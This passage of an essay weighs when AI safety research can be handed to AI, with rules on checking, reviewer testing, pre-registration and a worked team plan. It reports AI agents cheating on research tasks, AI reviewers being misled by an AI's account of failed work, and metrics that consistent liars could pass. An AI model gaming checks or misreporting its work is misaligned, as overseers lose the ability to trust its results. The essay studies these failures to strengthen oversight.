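Sceptics worry that if AI does well early on at tasks people can check, people will get used to relying on it and will then rely on it for judgements they can't check. Carlsmith acknowledges that the idea of AI solving the problem could obscure how much work people still have to do. Even well-trained people can stop checking, as with the pilots who missed more automation failures as they gained experience.

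Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models less capable than people, so the hardest judgements are the last that anybody can test. A company could therefore collect years of successes without learning much about whether its methods work on more capable models, the case it cares about most. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of an internal Anthropic document, also expresses the view that most current models are pretty well aligned.

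This is a strong argument against using a good record on one kind of task to justify delegating another kind. It doesn't count against delegating more tasks of the same kind, where the record is relevant.

### When people may be too slow

The best argument for accepting work that people can't fully check is that they may not have time to do it themselves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that AI development suits automation because its results are fairly easy to verify and AI can keep improving on various metrics. If AI speeds up that work while alignment still depends on a few people, Carlsmith expects them to run out of time unless companies slow down considerably.

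A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that this imbalance might be permanent, because a company can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue but has to judge alignment by fallible human opinion. If so, the time pressure is worse than it looks, but automating alignment research is less likely to relieve it.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* goes furthest, arguing that deferring to AI on nearly everything is probably the best option for a company that is in a great hurry and can't get more time, though a very risky one. It recommends using AI only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. A more capable AI would work faster, but people would still need months to prepare a safe handover. The essay also allows for a partial handover, in which people might keep the strategic decisions and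 leave other work to AI.

Whether unchecked help is better than none depends on what the company would do without a solution. As an invented example, suppose people working alone have a 10% chance of finishing the necessary research in time, and a 90% chance of being right if they do. With AI, they have an 80% chance of finishing in time, but only a 60% chance of being right if they do. Suppose also that releasing the next system without a sound solution always ends in disaster.

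| | People alone | With unchecked AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solution in time | 9% | 48% |
| Wrong solution that looks sound | 1% | 32% |
| No solution, and the company knows it | 90% | 20% |
| Disaster if the company releases anyway | 91% | 52% |
| Disaster if the company waits for a solution | 1% | 32% |

If the company will release the system whatever happens, AI help nearly halves the risk of disaster. If the company would otherwise wait, the same help makes disaster 32 times as likely, because a company that would have recognized its ignorance becomes falsely confident instead. Waiting is also risky, since a less careful competitor may go ahead. But a company that uses lack of time to justify unchecked AI research should first explain why it can't wait, and it should still run the checks that take only an afternoon.

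### Rules for delegating

A team should decide which tasks to delegate to AI by how well it can check the results, rather than by how much help it wants. Anthropic's staff already roughly do this, and automated researchers have had their clearest successes on tasks with a reliable score. Under this rule, people give up some of the help they would value most, since AI often saves the most time in unfamiliar fields. The rule fails when people are wrong about what they can check, so they should decide in advance how they will check a result and try that method on a case with a known answer.

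The alignment researcher with 400 test runs could simulate agents that break rules at a rate she has chosen, and count how often the AI's 95% interval contains that rate. If her simulated runs are grouped like her real ones, the interval will contain it only about half the time, and she will know something is wrong. But if she doesn't know that grouping matters and simulates 400 independent runs, the faulty method will pass this check.

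A statistician would probably notice the problem, so it makes sense to pair AI work in an unfamiliar area with a specialist reviewer. The evidence for this is mixed. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught more errors than beginners but only 46% of them, and the endoscopy experts did no better than their colleagues. In the invented example of the unfamiliar task, a reviewer who catches 90% of the AI's errors would cut the undetected error rate from 14.9% to 2.4%, but one who catches 46% would cut it only to about 12%.

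Specialists are also scarce, and there may be none on the newest questions. Adding a second reader doesn't always reduce errors, since pairs of people in the flight simulator made as many as individuals. Reviewers should therefore hear how the researcher collected the data, and say how they would analyse it, before they see the AI's analysis. This may take only a few minutes for somebody who knows the field.

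A team can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in the work they review. OpenAI did this with computer code, and Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another tries to find them with AI help. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Getting within about ten points either way would take roughly 80 planted errors, which is almost 70 hours of reviewing at 50 minutes each, the time OpenAI's contractors typically spent.

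People can plant only the errors they can think of, which may be easier to find than the ones they can't. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and have found 14 real ones. They would estimate that the work contained 20 real errors and that they had missed six. But if they catch real errors only half as often as planted ones, the work contained 40 and they missed 26. A low score is therefore a good reason to stop relying on a reviewer, but a high score is weaker evidence that the reviewer catches most real errors. People can test AI reviewers the same way, provided that the instructions don't hint at what was planted. Redwood Research found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for.

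When a team expects to use a method repeatedly, its members should have AI explain the method before they start using it. The trial with the Trio library gives some support for this, though the programmers who asked for explanations may simply have been better learners. Learning takes time, so this isn't worth doing for every small task. The AI's explanation can also miss the same things as its analysis. It helps to ask what the method assumes about the data and what would make it fail. The alignment researcher might then read that her runs have to be independent, and realise that they are not.

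Teams should also register the final test before anyone sees a result. If an agent tries 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Most of the confirmed cheating in Anthropic's August study relied on luck in a similar way. Registration takes little effort if it covers only the final test. Also registering how the agents should search could hurt their results, since a fixed sequence of steps made them do worse in the April experiment. Registration doesn't help if the registered method is wrong, because the researcher could register the faulty interval and follow her plan perfectly.

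Finally, people should give less weight to results that share a model or an assumption. The argument for this is mostly arithmetic, as in the example of the ten favourable papers, but some evidence also suggests that AI systems mislead one another. In Redwood Research's experience, an AI's account of its own work sometimes convinced an AI reviewer that the work had succeeded when it had failed, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

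One way to apply the rule is to group results that could all be wrong for the same reason, and count each group as little more than one result. This sometimes means discounting good evidence, or paying for a separate check by people or another company's model. Researchers can't use the rule to correct for an assumption that nobody has noticed.

### A team with three jobs

Suppose a team of four has a month before its company decides whether to release a model. The team has to run an experiment in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), design a new metric for deception, and advise on the release. It could divide the work like this.

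| Job | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability experiment | Writes the code, runs the variations and analyses the results | Register the prediction and repeat the main result |
| Deception metric | Drafts scenarios, builds the test and looks for ways to cheat it | Decide what counts as deception and try the metric on models known to lie |
| Release advice | Collects evidence, lists shared assumptions and argues against release | Make the judgement |

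The experiment tests whether one component inside the model makes it agree with users' mistakes. The team can delegate nearly all of this work to AI, because it can check the answer on new prompts. If the answer is yes, switching the component off should make the model agree less, and switching off similar components chosen at random should not. Even then, other components might cause the same behaviour elsewhere, so the result shouldn't have much influence on the release advice.

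The time saved may be smaller than the team hopes. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimated that better tools for using existing AI could make the work three to five times as fast. Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The researcher's team had moved from toy models to real ones, so each run took longer and the results were harder to interpret. If AI speeds up the work only by removing part of it, it would remove 67–80% under the first estimate and 33–50% under the second.

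People should spend much more of their own time on the deception metric, because a flaw in it would affect every later result that uses it. Suppose the AI proposes counting how often the model gives an answer under pressure that contradicts the one it gives when asked neutrally. A model that tells the same lie both times would get a perfect score, even though the measure sounds sensible. The agents in the August study worked on a fault defined in much the same way.

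The team could find this out by training a small model to lie consistently and running the metric on it. It should also try the metric on a model that is honest but often mistaken, to check that the metric doesn't count ignorance as deception. These tests are slow to build and cover only the kinds of lying the team has thought of. The team will also have to repeat some of this work for later models, since Chen and colleagues warn that benchmarks need adjusting as models become more capable. If the metric fails on the known liars, the team can still investigate the cases it flags, but it shouldn't treat a good score as evidence of safety.

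People should make the release judgement themselves, although there is little evidence that they are good at it. An AI's judgement would be just as hard to check, and if the same AI had produced much of the evidence, it might overlook the same errors again. AI is more useful as a critic, since evidence of danger is easier to check than evidence of safety. The team could therefore let any of several AI advisers trigger an investigation but none approve the release.

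This arrangement will cause some unnecessary delays. If each of five advisers raises a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. The arrangement will also fail if all five share a blind spot, so at least one critic should be a person from outside the team.

After a month, the team may still not know whether the model is safe. In that case, it should say so and ask for more time or for a release to fewer users. The company may decide to go ahead anyway, but the team shouldn't let a fluent AI-written assessment make that decision look better supported than it is.
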